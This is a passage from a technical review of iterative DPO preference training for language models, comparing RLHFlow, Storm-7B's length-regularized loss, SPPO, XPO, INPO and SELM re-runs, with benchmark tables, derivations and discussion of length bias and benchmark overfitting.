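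| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 29.1 | 22.1 | 24.3 |
| Average length | 656 | 382 | 745 |
| GSM8K | 80.7 | 78.8 | 78.9 |
| MMLU | 65.3 | 65.5 | 64.9 |
| HumanEval | 64.6 | 66.5 | 63.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 62.2 | 60.4 | 59.9 |
| ARC | 64.3 | 65.1 | 63.6 |
| MBPP | 60.8 | 62.4 | 60.8 |

Two of the main model's scores differ from those in the paper's main results. AlpacaEval differs by only 0.1, but TruthfulQA is 62.2 here and 60.4 in the main results. The concise model also scores 60.4, so someone may have swapped two entries.

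The penalty shortened the answers by 42%. It raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 6.9 points and lowered the Arena-Hard score by 7.0 points. The AlpacaEval gain was smaller in the paper's first version, from 37.2% to 41.9%. Some academic scores rose and others fell, all by less than two points.

Dong and colleagues take the Arena-Hard result as a sign that the benchmark needs its own length control, which it later got. This is plausible because LMSYS had raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by more than six points just by asking it for detail. But Arena-Hard's requests are difficult and mostly technical, so an answer cut by two-fifths may leave out something the user needed, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

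The concise model's result weakens the case for iterative training on Arena-Hard. The model scored 22.1, about the same as offline DPO (22.4) and within the confidence interval that LMSYS gave for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Much of the main model's advantage on the benchmark therefore depended on writing longer answers. We can't tell whether iterative DPO would still score higher at equal length without knowing the average length of the offline model's answers.

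The 6.9-point AlpacaEval gain may also partly reflect a change in length, because the benchmark's length correction is imperfect. LC win rates still moved when Dubois and colleagues only asked models to be briefer or more detailed. The concise model may well give better answers to simple instructions, perhaps because the penalty removed pairs in which padding had decided the preference, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

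### A different reward model

In the more informative of the two ablations, Dong and colleagues ran the loop with the public reward model UltraRM-13B in place of their own. The chat model trained on its labels wrote the longest answers of the three, consistent with UltraRM-13B's stronger length bias. This chat model's LC win rate was 10.5 points below the main model's, and its Arena-Hard score was 4.8 points lower.

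It also scored slightly lower than the offline baseline on AlpacaEval (20.7% versus 22.5%) and only slightly higher on Arena-Hard. Three rounds of sampling and training with this reward model therefore gained almost nothing over one pass through a public dataset, whereas iterating with a better source of labels did improve results.

The run that used UltraRM-13B as its reward model matched or scored below the main model on every academic test, trailing by at most 2.3 points. Dong and colleagues attribute this to UltraRM-13B's weak reasoning, which leaves it unable to give useful labels on math and code. For example, they say it may favor heavily commented code, which looks helpful but is useless to the people who evaluate it. Because the differences are small, this explanation rests more on the reward model's known weaknesses than on the scores.

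They also noticed that training converged faster and reached a lower loss with UltraRM-13B than with their own reward model. The UltraRM-13B run still produced the worse chat model. They suggest that UltraRM-13B's preferences are more consistent and so easier to learn. A preference for length would fit that description, since it is a simple pattern that recurs across prompts.

Dong and colleagues note that this verbose model beats the concise one on Arena-Hard, 24.3 to 22.1, despite an LC win rate 17 points lower. They take this as further evidence that Arena-Hard rewards verbosity. The 2.2-point difference is within noise, but the gap between the models clearly differs across the two benchmarks.

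The ablation shows that the choice of reward model matters a great deal, but not which property was responsible, because the two reward models differ in more than one way. Each result also comes from a single run.

### The higher scores they didn't publish a model for

The versions that Dong and colleagues rejected for their poor academic results reached an LC win rate of 44.84% and an Arena-Hard score of 35.7. The team doesn't say how far the academic scores fell, how many prompts it used in the human evaluation that guided its choice, or who judged the answers.

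It is also unclear which judge settings produced the 44.84%. The improvement was 7.6 points if they were the settings used for the original 37.2%, or 13.5 points if they were the standard ones. Taken at face value, 44.84% would put an 8B model ahead of Claude 3 Opus, which scored 40.5% on AlpacaEval and 60.4 on Arena-Hard. Dong and colleagues sensibly conclude that small models can overfit these benchmarks and that a high score may overstate what a model can do.

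The team deserves credit for not simply publishing the model with its best chat score. But its finding of no significant regression on academic benchmarks applies to a model it chose over others that had regressed. Iterative DPO can avoid the alignment tax, but not reliably, and a developer who picked checkpoints by AlpacaEval score alone could end up with one that had regressed.

### Which checkpoint has which scores?

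At least four releases have names that are easy to confuse, and the abstract of the TMLR version refers to "our trained LLM" without naming a checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Publisher | LC AlpacaEval 2.0 on its card |
|---|---|---|
| SFR-Iterative-DPO-LLaMA-3-8B-R | Salesforce (withdrawn) | 37.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-SFR-Iterative-DPO-R | Salesforce | 31.3% |
| LLaMA-3-8B-SFR-Iterative-DPO-Concise-R | Salesforce | None |
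| LLaMA3-iterative-DPO-final | RLHFlow | 37.2% |

Salesforce's first release, *SFR-Iterative-DPO-Llama-3-8B-R*, survives as a copy uploaded by another user, with the original model card. That user guesses that Salesforce deleted it because it had the wrong license, a non-commercial Creative Commons one instead of Meta's Llama 3 license. The replacement, *Llama-3-8B-SFR-Iterative-DPO-R*, has the Llama 3 license. Salesforce corrected the AlpacaEval score to 31.3% on the new card and left the other eight scores unchanged, so this is probably the same model under a new name.

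The concise model has its own repository, Salesforce's *LLaMA-3-8B-SFR-Iterative-DPO-Concise-R*, but its text file is only 187 bytes, too short to hold a table of results.

RLHFlow describes its release, *LLaMA3-iterative-DPO-final*, as an unofficial checkpoint. It is "more like the concise version in the report", according to a note on the model card, because licensing problems were holding up the main model. Yet the benchmark table on the same card gives 37.2%, 8.46 and 29.1, which are the main model's scores under the original judge settings. If the note is right, users should expect shorter answers and an Arena-Hard score nearer 22 than 29. A score of 22 would look like a failure to reproduce the card, but it would be consistent with the paper's result for the concise model.

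## How was Storm-7B trained, and what does its 50.5% score rest on?

For its concise model, RLHFlow subtracted a length penalty from the reward before choosing pairs. In June 2024, Liu, Zhou and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Shanghai AI Laboratory put the penalty into the DPO loss instead. They used this loss to train Storm-7B, which they presented in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*. The model reached a length-controlled (LC) win rate of 50.5% against GPT-4 Preview on AlpacaEval 2.0. A score of 50% is a tie with the baseline, so they described the model as on a par with GPT-4. Storm-7B's results on other benchmarks are much weaker.

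### A length term in the loss

For one pair, the length-regularized loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens. Storm-7B used $\alpha = 0.02$. With $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary DPO loss.

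The plus sign makes the model learn less from pairs in which the chosen answer is the longer one. For these pairs, the added term raises the quantity inside $\sigma$, which lowers the loss, and a pair with a low loss has little effect on the model.

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derived this loss by adding a length penalty to the KL-regularized objective:

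$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha |y|\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The exact solution has the same form as before, with $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$ in place of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - \alpha |y|}{\beta}\Big)$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) + \alpha |y|$$

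As in ordinary DPO, $Z(x)$ cancels, but the two lengths usually differ and stay in the formula.

A penalty of 0.02 per token is strong. Suppose a judge prefers the longer of two answers 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, and that answer is 100 tokens longer. The penalty changes the ideal model's margin in favor of the longer answer from 1 to $1 - 0.02 \times 100 = -1$, so the ideal model shifts toward the shorter answer. It would shift toward the longer answer only if the judge preferred that answer more than 88% of the time, since $\sigma(2) = 0.88$.

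### How much weight each pair gets

In actual training, each pair has one fixed label, and the gradient always makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The penalty changes only the weight on each pair's gradient, which is $\sigma(-u)$, where $u$ is the whole quantity inside $\sigma$.

While the model and the reference are still identical, every pair has a preference margin of zero. In one such pair, the chosen answer might be 100 tokens shorter than the rejected one, and in another, 100 tokens longer.

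$$\text{shorter winner:}\quad u = 0.02 \times (-100) = -2, \qquad \sigma(2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} = 0.881$$

$$\text{longer winner:}\quad u = 0.02 \times 100 = 2, \qquad \sigma(-2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{2}} = 0.119$$

The ratio is $0.881 / 0.119 = e^2$, or about 7.4. It does not depend on $\beta$, because the margins are zero.

| Chosen answer compared with the rejected one | $u$ | Loss | Gradient weight |
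|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens shorter | −6 | 6.002 | 0.998 |
| 100 tokens shorter | −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| Same length | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 100 tokens longer | +2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 300 tokens longer | +6 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

At a difference of 300 tokens, a pair with a longer winner has almost no effect, however much better the longer answer is.

The loss can thus shorten answers without reversing any label. For example, if the winner is 100 tokens longer in 60% of a batch's pairs and 100 tokens shorter in the other 40%, ordinary DPO starts with a weight of 0.5 on every pair, so the total push is 0.30 toward longer answers and 0.20 toward shorter ones. With the penalty, the totals are 0.07 and 0.35, a ratio of about five to one in favor of shorter answers. Park and colleagues describe the penalty as a separate learning rate for each example.

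The weights also change during training. With $\beta = 0.1$, the shorter winner's log-ratio must rise by 20 relative to the loser's before the pair's weight falls to 0.5, where an ordinary DPO pair starts.

### Length as a second objective

Four of Storm-7B's developers had already arrived at a more general loss. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, wanted to train models for several goals at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, with a chosen weight on each. Their method, multi-objective DPO (MODPO), learns one goal from preference pairs and brings in the others as a margin inside the loss. With two goals, a weight of $w$ on the first and a known reward $r_2$ for the second, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is

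$$\frac{\beta}{w}\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right) - \frac{1-w}{w}\big(r_2(x,y_w) - r_2(x,y_l)\big)$$

Now let the second goal be brevity, with $r_2 = -|y|$. The two minus signs cancel, and the second part becomes $\frac{1-w}{w}(|y_w| - |y_l|)$. This is the Storm-7B loss with $\alpha = (1-w)/w$ and $\beta$ replaced by $\beta/w$. For $\alpha = 0.02$, $w$ is about 0.98, so the preference reward gets 98% of the weight and the token count gets 2%. The 2% has a large effect because answers differ by hundreds of tokens, while rewards usually differ by a few points.

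In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues first had to train a reward model for the second goal. A length penalty needs only a token count, so it adds almost no computation to DPO.

### What earlier tests of the penalty found

Park and colleagues tested the loss on ordinary offline DPO with a small model, Pythia-2.8B, and two human preference datasets. In Anthropic's dialogue data, the chosen answers were about 5% longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7. DPO without length regularization produced a model whose answers averaged about twice the length of those in the dataset. The length-regularized models stayed much closer to the SFT model's answer length.

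The reason seems to be that DPO extrapolates. Park and colleagues calculated the reward implied by the trained model's log-ratios and found that it had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's answers. On new answers from the trained model, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in that reward. Sampling fresh answers in each round could in principle correct this by adding pairs in which an overlong answer loses, but only if the reward model scores those answers lower.

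A larger $\beta$ also kept answers short by holding the model near its reference. But at the same answer length, models with a small $\beta$ and a length penalty had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summarization, as judged by GPT-4. At the same $\beta$, adding the penalty made no statistically significant difference to the win rate. Penalizing length directly therefore looks better than restricting all changes from the reference, at least for one small model and two datasets of short texts.

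### The recipe

| Choice | Storm-7B |
|---|---|
| Starting model | OpenChat-3.5-0106, a chat model built on Mistral-7B |
| Prompt set | Nectar, after removing prompts that overlap with AlpacaEval |
| Samples per prompt | 2 |
| Reward model | Starling-RM-34B |
| Pair selection in rounds two and three | Higher reward against lower |
| Length penalty | None in round one, then $\alpha = 0.02$ |
| Weights trained | A small added set (LoRA) |
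| Rounds of sampling | 2, although the developers count three rounds |

The first of Storm-7B's three rounds was offline DPO, because it involved no sampling. It used the top-ranked answers already in Nectar, the dataset RLHFlow used for its offline baseline. Nectar has 183,000 prompts with seven answers each, from models including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*. GPT-4 ranked the answers. Only the second and third rounds used on-policy data.

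Sampling two answers per prompt produces smaller reward gaps within pairs than Snorkel's five or RLHFlow's eight. If rewards are normally distributed, two random answers differ by about 1.13 standard deviations on average, compared with 2.85 for the best and worst of eight. The reward model will pick the wrong winner more often when the answers are this close, but choosing between two amplifies its length bias less than picking the best and worst of eight.

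The reward model is almost five times the size of the chat model. Zhu, Frick and colleagues built it by training Yi-34B-Chat on GPT-4's rankings in Nectar, as described in *Starling-RM-34B*. Its preferences matched human votes in 80.7% of Chatbot Arena comparisons, up from 76.2% for the team's earlier 7B reward model. It scored 71.2% on a truthfulness test and 78.2% on a safety test. Ai2's *RewardBench* announcement listed it first among the five best models at the benchmark's launch, so it was a strong choice for an open project in early 2024.

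Zhu and colleagues also warn that the model is likely to share GPT-4's preferences, "including longer responses and certain response format". Because the labels carried that bias, training needed some way to keep answers from getting longer.

The overlap filter is good practice, but it covers only the chat model's prompts. The reward model was also trained on Nectar, and Zhu and colleagues mention no such filter on its model card. If Nectar contains AlpacaEval prompts, the reward model may have learned GPT-4's rankings of answers to some test questions. The effect on Storm-7B's training is probably small, because the reward model never scored answers to the removed prompts during that training.

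### The gains by round

| Model | LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5-0106 | 17.7% | – |
| After round one (Nectar's answers) | 29.4% | +11.7 |
| After round two (own answers) | 42.1% | +12.7 |
| After round three (own answers) | 50.5% | +8.4 |

Every gain is well outside the benchmark's margin of error, which is about 3.5 points either way at a win rate near 50%. The offline round added 11.7 of the total 32.8 points. RLHFlow gained a similar 12.3 points with offline DPO on Nectar, from a different starting model.

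The two on-policy rounds added 21.1 points, more than the 8.8-point difference between RLHFlow's offline and iterative models. Round two introduced both the length penalty and the model's own answers, so the table alone can't separate their effects. Round three still raised the score, but by less than round two.

Liu and colleagues say that the improvement came without more verbose answers. Their paper reports average lengths as high as 5,600, almost certainly in characters, even though the penalty is measured in tokens. The sample code on the *Storm-7B* model card caps the prompt and answer together at 2,048 tokens, so answers generated with that setting could not average 5,600 tokens.

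Like Storm-7B, Starling-LM-7B-beta started from OpenChat-3.5-0106 and used Nectar and Starling-RM-34B, but Zhu, Frick and colleagues trained it with PPO (*Starling-LM-7B-beta*). Its LC win rate on AlpacaEval was 25.8%, according to *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024), about half of Storm-7B's 50.5%. The comparison doesn't establish that iterative DPO is better than PPO, since the two teams also tuned their training differently and only one penalized length in its loss.

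### What happened without the penalty

Liu and colleagues also ran iterative DPO without the length term. The resulting model wrote far longer answers and had a raw win rate of 57.6%, but its LC win rate was 45.5%. The 12% that the paper mentions is the gap between these two rates, an estimate of how much the model gained from length alone.

The comparison clearly shows that iterative DPO with this reward model makes answers much longer and that the length penalty prevents this. It is less certain whether the penalty also makes the answers better. The LC win rate rose by 5.0 points, from 45.5% to 50.5%, but that is close to the largest change that noise alone could produce with 805 prompts, and the LC win rate corrects for length imperfectly.

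Most of Storm-7B's improvement therefore doesn't depend on the penalty. Without it, the model still gained 27.8 points over OpenChat after length correction. A developer who looked only at raw win rates would have kept the verbose model, because its 57.6% is an excellent score and raw win rates don't correct for length.

### Searching for a better answer at test time

The 50.5% comes from one answer per prompt. Liu and colleagues also tried two ways of spending more computation on each answer.

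Beam search follows several partial answers at once and keeps those with the highest total probability, instead of drawing each word at random. Liu and colleagues report a 5% gain, presumably in percentage points, which would bring the LC win rate to about 55%. Beam search uses only the chat model's own probabilities, so this gain doesn't come from additional use of the reward model. The sample code draws words at a temperature of 1.0, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding unlucky draws.

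With best-of-64, Storm-7B generates 64 answers to each prompt and Starling-RM-34B picks one. This raised the LC win rate by 11.1 points to 61.6%, above GPT-4o. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so the method requires generating and scoring 51,520 answers. Like Snorkel's best-of-16 result, the score measures two models working together.

Best-of-64 also uses the reward model to choose among 64 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt, so any overlap between those prompts and the reward model's training data could matter more at this step than it did during Storm-7B's training.

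### Where the target length came from

A length penalty needs a target length, which the preference data don't provide. If $\alpha$ is too small, answers keep growing, but if it is too large, the model leaves out useful content. Liu and colleagues took their target from the answer lengths of the top models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard.

This is a sensible way to avoid extremes, but it means the benchmark influenced the training settings as well as measuring the result, and removing overlapping prompts doesn't prevent that. It is a mild form of tuning to the test, since it sets only one number and doesn't reveal the questions. Still, AlpacaEval's instructions are mostly simple, and a length that suits them may be too short for a request to debug a program.

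The top-ranked models' output lengths also aren't a neutral standard for how long a response should be, because the judge may favor longer outputs. Tatsu Lab cautions about this on the leaderboard site and says the judge may also favor models fine-tuned on GPT-4's outputs.

Choosing a length near that of the leading models does make the score more reliable, because the regression that corrects for length has little to adjust when a model's answers are about as long as the baseline's. The verbose model's 45.5% required a much larger adjustment, so it is less certain.

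On the model card, Liu and colleagues name two limits of their work. First, they use only GPT-4 to approximate human judgment, and it also influenced the training labels. Second, the penalty measures length rather than verbosity. It treats every token alike, even though a long answer can consist entirely of useful steps and a short one can be half pleasantries. They suggest training a reward model to recognize verbosity and using its score in place of the token count, which the MODPO loss would allow without further changes.

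### The same model on harder tests

Storm-7B scored 20.7 on Arena-Hard v0.1, and the version trained without the length penalty scored 22.1. The difference is well within noise, since LMSYS gives intervals of about two points either way at this level. The benchmark had no length control, so nearly matching this much more verbose version is a respectable result for the penalty. RLHFlow's concise model lost seven points in the corresponding comparison.

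On Arena-Hard, however, Storm-7B scored below GPT-4 and about the same as Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Starling-LM-7B-beta. In LMSYS's table from April 2024, the four versions of GPT-4 scored between 37.9 and 82.6, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 20.6, and Starling-LM-7B-beta scored 23.0. Storm-7B had no lead over Starling on Arena-Hard, even though its LC win rate on AlpacaEval was twice Starling's.

Arena-Hard's baseline is also weaker than GPT-4 Preview, whose January 2024 successor had a 78% win rate against it. Storm-7B tied with GPT-4 Preview on mostly simple instructions but lost heavily to the weaker model on difficult, technical requests. The description "GPT-4 level" is therefore accurate only for simple instructions scored by a GPT-4 judge.

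On MT-Bench, the score rose from 6.59 to 7.02. That is more than the one or two tenths that chance could easily explain, but it is still modest evidence because the benchmark has only 80 questions. Both scores are low for models of this kind. Zhu and colleagues report 8.12 for Starling-LM-7B-beta, which started from the same OpenChat model. Liu and colleagues may have used a stricter version of the judge, so their two scores are safer to compare only with each other.

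The result is worse on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems, where accuracy fell from 72.02% to 65.81%, or from 950 correct answers to 868. The decline is too large to attribute to chance and is hard to reconcile with the model card, where Liu and colleagues report "no significant degradation" on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of academic tests that includes GSM8K. RLHFlow's iterative model gained 6.5 points on GSM8K.

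The length penalty is one possible cause, because models often solve more problems when they write out each step, which makes their answers longer. But shorter answers don't have to mean worse reasoning. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a later method that adds no penalty and instead reduces the influence of length by changing how DPO calculates an answer's likelihood. Models trained with this method wrote answers 10% to 40% shorter and improved most clearly in reasoning.

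## What happened when other teams re-ran or changed these recipes?

Several teams have re-run iterative DPO with Snorkel's or RLHFlow's components, nearly always as a baseline for their own method. They had little reason to tune the baseline as carefully as their own method, but their runs are still the best evidence on whether the gains can be repeated.

Wu and colleagues, at UCLA and Carnegie Mellon, stayed closest to Snorkel's recipe. In May 2024 they reused its starting model, its three sets of prompts, PairRM and its setting of five answers per prompt, but replaced the DPO loss with one they call self-play preference optimization (SPPO).

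### How SPPO changes the loss

PairRM's verdicts can form cycles, which the hidden scores that DPO assumes cannot represent. Wu and colleagues therefore treat training as a game between two models, in which each writes an answer and PairRM gives the odds of either one winning. The goal is a model that no opponent beats more than half the time, known as a Nash equilibrium. A standard way to approach it is to repeat the update

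$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big)$$

where $P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)$ is the probability that answer $y$ beats an answer from the current model. This has the same form as DPO's exact solution. The win probability takes the place of the reward, the latest model is the reference, and $\eta$ corresponds to $1/\beta$.

Taking logarithms gives each answer a target for its log-ratio. Wu and colleagues approximate $\log Z(x)$ by $\eta/2$ and train on the squared distance from the target:

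$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPPO}}(y) = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\Big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\right)^2$$

They add up this loss for the best and the worst of the five answers. The estimate $\hat P$ is the answer's average win probability against all five samples, including itself. If PairRM gives the best answer probabilities of 0.5 (against itself), 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the average is 0.7. The model card for a later checkpoint, UCLA-AGI's *Mistral7B-PairRM-SPPO*, lists $\eta = 1000$. With that value, the best answer's target is $1000 \times (0.7 - 0.5) = 200$, and an answer with an average of 0.3 has a target of −200. One pass over the data won't bring the model anywhere near these targets, so they mainly determine whether training raises or lowers an answer's probability, and how strongly.

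Unlike DPO, SPPO uses the ranker's confidence. At the start of a round, it pushes up the probability of an answer with a 0.9 win probability four times as strongly as that of an answer at 0.6, while DPO weights all pairs equally. SPPO also sets a separate target for each answer, so it directly penalizes a drop in the chosen answer's probability. DPO can lower its loss despite such a drop, as happened in the outside run on Snorkel's data.

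### SPPO's runs of DPO and IPO

For comparison, Wu and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO and three of identity preference optimization (IPO), an earlier method that trains the gap between the two log-ratios toward a fixed value. The academic average covers the six Open LLM Leaderboard tests, including GSM8K. A dash means they reported no score.

| Model | LC AlpacaEval 2.0 | Raw win rate | Length in characters | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard v0.1 | Academic average | GSM8K |
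|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 17.11% | 14.72% | 1,676 | 7.51 | 12.6 | 65.74 | 41.93 |
| Snorkel's model | 26.39% | 30.22% | 2,736 | 7.58 | 20.7 | 66.31 | 36.77 |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.81% | 20.44% | 1,723 | 7.02 | – | 65.62 | 40.33 |
| DPO, round 2 | 24.23% | 24.46% | 2,028 | 7.06 | – | 65.38 | 39.95 |
| DPO, round 3 | 22.30% | 23.39% | 2,189 | 7.09 | – | 64.52 | 32.30 |
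| IPO, round 1 | 23.78% | 20.77% | 1,693 | – | – | 66.52 | 43.75 |
| IPO, round 2 | 21.08% | 23.38% | 2,660 | – | – | 64.66 | 39.20 |
| IPO, round 3 | 20.06% | 22.47% | 2,760 | – | – | 64.72 | 37.45 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 24.79% | 23.51% | 1,855 | 7.21 | 18.7 | 66.67 | 43.82 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 26.89% | 27.62% | 2,019 | 7.49 | 20.4 | 66.75 | 44.35 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.53% | 31.02% | 2,163 | 7.59 | 23.3 | 66.40 | 42.68 |

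Wu and colleagues' DPO run reproduced only part of Snorkel's result. Its raw win rate rose by 8.7 points over three rounds, compared with Snorkel's 15.5, although the model, prompts and ranker were the same. Snorkel's model also beats the re-run on MT-Bench, the academic average and GSM8K. Snorkel never published its DPO settings, so Wu and colleagues had to choose their own and probably chose worse ones.

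After three rounds, SPPO's LC win rate is 6.2 points above that of the DPO re-run but only 2.1 points above that of Snorkel's model, a difference within the margin of error. SPPO and Snorkel's model are tied on MT-Bench, and SPPO's 2.6-point lead on Arena-Hard is also small for that benchmark. SPPO's clearer advantages are that its answers are about a fifth shorter than those of Snorkel's model and its GSM8K score didn't fall.

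Wu and colleagues also used PairRM to compare the models with each other. It ranked each new round above the previous one for all three methods, and ranked IPO above SPPO in round three. On AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 judges, IPO's LC win rate fell in every round after the first and ended 8.5 points below SPPO's. This disagreement between the two judges is the over-optimization to expect from a frozen reward model.

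SPPO also declined when it was run for more rounds. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, extended it to nine rounds, and the best model came from round three, with an LC win rate of 29.17%. SPPO limits how far the model moves in each round but not how far it moves in total. When they added a penalty for moving away from the original Mistral model, the third round reached 35.44%. They chose the type of penalty partly for its effect on the LC win rate, so some of that gain may be specific to AlpacaEval. Two of SPPO's developers were on this team, which makes the decline they found more credible.

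The later SPPO checkpoint, trained with win probabilities estimated from three answers instead of five, has a higher LC win rate (30.46%) than the paper's original model. But UCLA-AGI refers users to the original, which it expects to improve more consistently across tasks.

### Re-runs of the RLHFlow recipe

RLHFlow published its SFT model, prompts and reward models, so other teams could change one part of the workflow and keep the rest.

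Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, wanted the model to try more unusual answers. They argue that iterative DPO explores only by chance, and that if the starting model almost never writes the best answer, the loop may never find it. They prove this for a simple case with two possible answers. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, some starting model exists for which online DPO has a fixed chance of remaining clearly worse than the best model for

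$$T \le \tfrac{1}{2}\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{8\beta}\Big)$$

rounds. That is about 6 rounds at $\beta = 0.05$ but 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. The same argument covers iterative DPO, which collects a large batch of pairs in each round instead of one. This is a worst case, and RLHFlow's $\beta$ of 0.1 is outside the range, although a given $\beta$ means little without knowing the scale of the rewards.

Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

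$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{XPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\tilde y_i$ is an answer from the reference model. Minimizing the new term makes such answers less likely, which pushes the model toward answers the reference model would rarely write. The DPO term limits this, because unusual answers that lose their comparisons raise the loss.

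Xie and colleagues tested XPO by running three rounds of RLHFlow's workflow with and without XPO's extra term. They sampled two answers per prompt instead of eight and labeled them with RLHFlow's pairwise model.

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) introduces INPO, which, like SPPO, seeks a Nash equilibrium. Its loss needs only the winner of each pair, not an estimated win probability, and it keeps the model close to both the SFT model and the latest one. The experiments sampled eight answers per prompt, as RLHFlow did, and also ran iterative DPO with each of RLHFlow's two reward models.

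| Iterative DPO run | Answers per prompt | Source of labels | LC AlpacaEval 2.0, SFT to final | Arena-Hard v0.1, SFT to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow's own | 8 | Bradley-Terry model | 10.2% to 31.3% | 5.6 to 29.1 |
| Xie and colleagues | 2 | Pairwise model | 9.1% to 27.3% | 9.4 to 24.9 |
| *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* | 8 | Bradley-Terry model | 16.0% to 28.3% | 10.2 to 24.2 |
| *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* | 8 | Pairwise model | 16.0% to 28.5% | 10.2 to 29.6 |

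All three re-runs produced large gains, so the main result holds up. They scored three to four points below RLHFlow's 31.3% on AlpacaEval, but Xie and colleagues say a different random seed can cause a gap of about that size. The pairwise model made no difference on AlpacaEval but added 5.4 points on Arena-Hard, where many questions are technical. RLHFlow had left that comparison for later.

Both teams started from the same downloaded SFT model, but one measured its LC win rate at 9.1% and the other at 16.0%. Their scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 32.6% and 24.8%, differ even more, and in the opposite direction. Both teams supposedly used the same judge, so the differences may come from how they prompted the models or sampled the answers. It is therefore safer to compare scores within a paper than between papers.

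Xie and colleagues also tested RLHFlow's released final model and got 31.7% on AlpacaEval and 23.1 on Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval score matches that of RLHFlow's main model, but the Arena-Hard score is close to that of its concise model. Neither the note on the model card nor the table beneath it fits both results. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored slightly higher than RLHFlow's model on AlpacaEval in the same test, so RLHFlow's lead there did not reappear.

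Among the new methods, XPO beat the matching DPO run by 2.0 points on AlpacaEval and 2.3 on Arena-Hard, less than the variation between seeds. INPO with the pairwise model beat iterative DPO by much more, 14.1 points on AlpacaEval (reaching 42.6%) and 8.2 on Arena-Hard (reaching 37.8). In the same experiments, SPPO beat iterative DPO by 4.3 points on AlpacaEval but was about level with it on Arena-Hard (29.2 against 29.6).

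### A tuned baseline with PairRM

*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SELM, a method that adds nearly the same term as XPO. The project is closer to Snorkel's than to RLHFlow's. It uses PairRM and UltraFeedback, and its code repository, *Self-Exploring Language Models (SELM)*, builds on the Alignment Handbook, Hugging Face's training code.

In each round, the current model generates one new answer per prompt. PairRM ranks it against the chosen and rejected answers from UltraFeedback, and the best and worst of the three become the pair. Some pairs may therefore contain no on-policy answer.

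Zhang and colleagues searched systematically for good iterative DPO settings, then ran their own method with the same settings, so their iterative DPO baseline is the most carefully tuned of the group.

| LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Start | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 | DPO, round 3 | SELM, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-SFT, after one offline DPO stage | 15.41% | 20.53% | 22.12% | 22.19% | 24.25% |
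| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92% | 30.89% | 33.91% | 33.17% | 34.67% |

The DPO gains are substantial, even for a Llama model that Meta had already put through preference training. Answer length barely changed, going from 1,899 to 1,930 characters for Llama and from 1,752 to 1,717 for Zephyr, so PairRM labels don't always lead to the growth seen in Snorkel's model. Keeping UltraFeedback's answers in the comparison may have helped, but no run tested that choice on its own. SELM's lead over the tuned DPO baseline is 1.5 to 2.1 points, again too small to be convincing.

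### Does iterative DPO make models worse at other tasks?

Wu and colleagues found that academic scores declined in later rounds for all three methods, including their own. They suggested that optimizing toward PairRM's preferences may not improve general ability and may even harm it.

For DPO, the decline came almost entirely from GSM8K, which fell by 9.6 points while the average of the other five tests rose from 70.5 to 71.0. MT-Bench also fell in the first round, then recovered slightly. Snorkel's model shows the same pattern, losing 5.2 points on GSM8K but improving on average.

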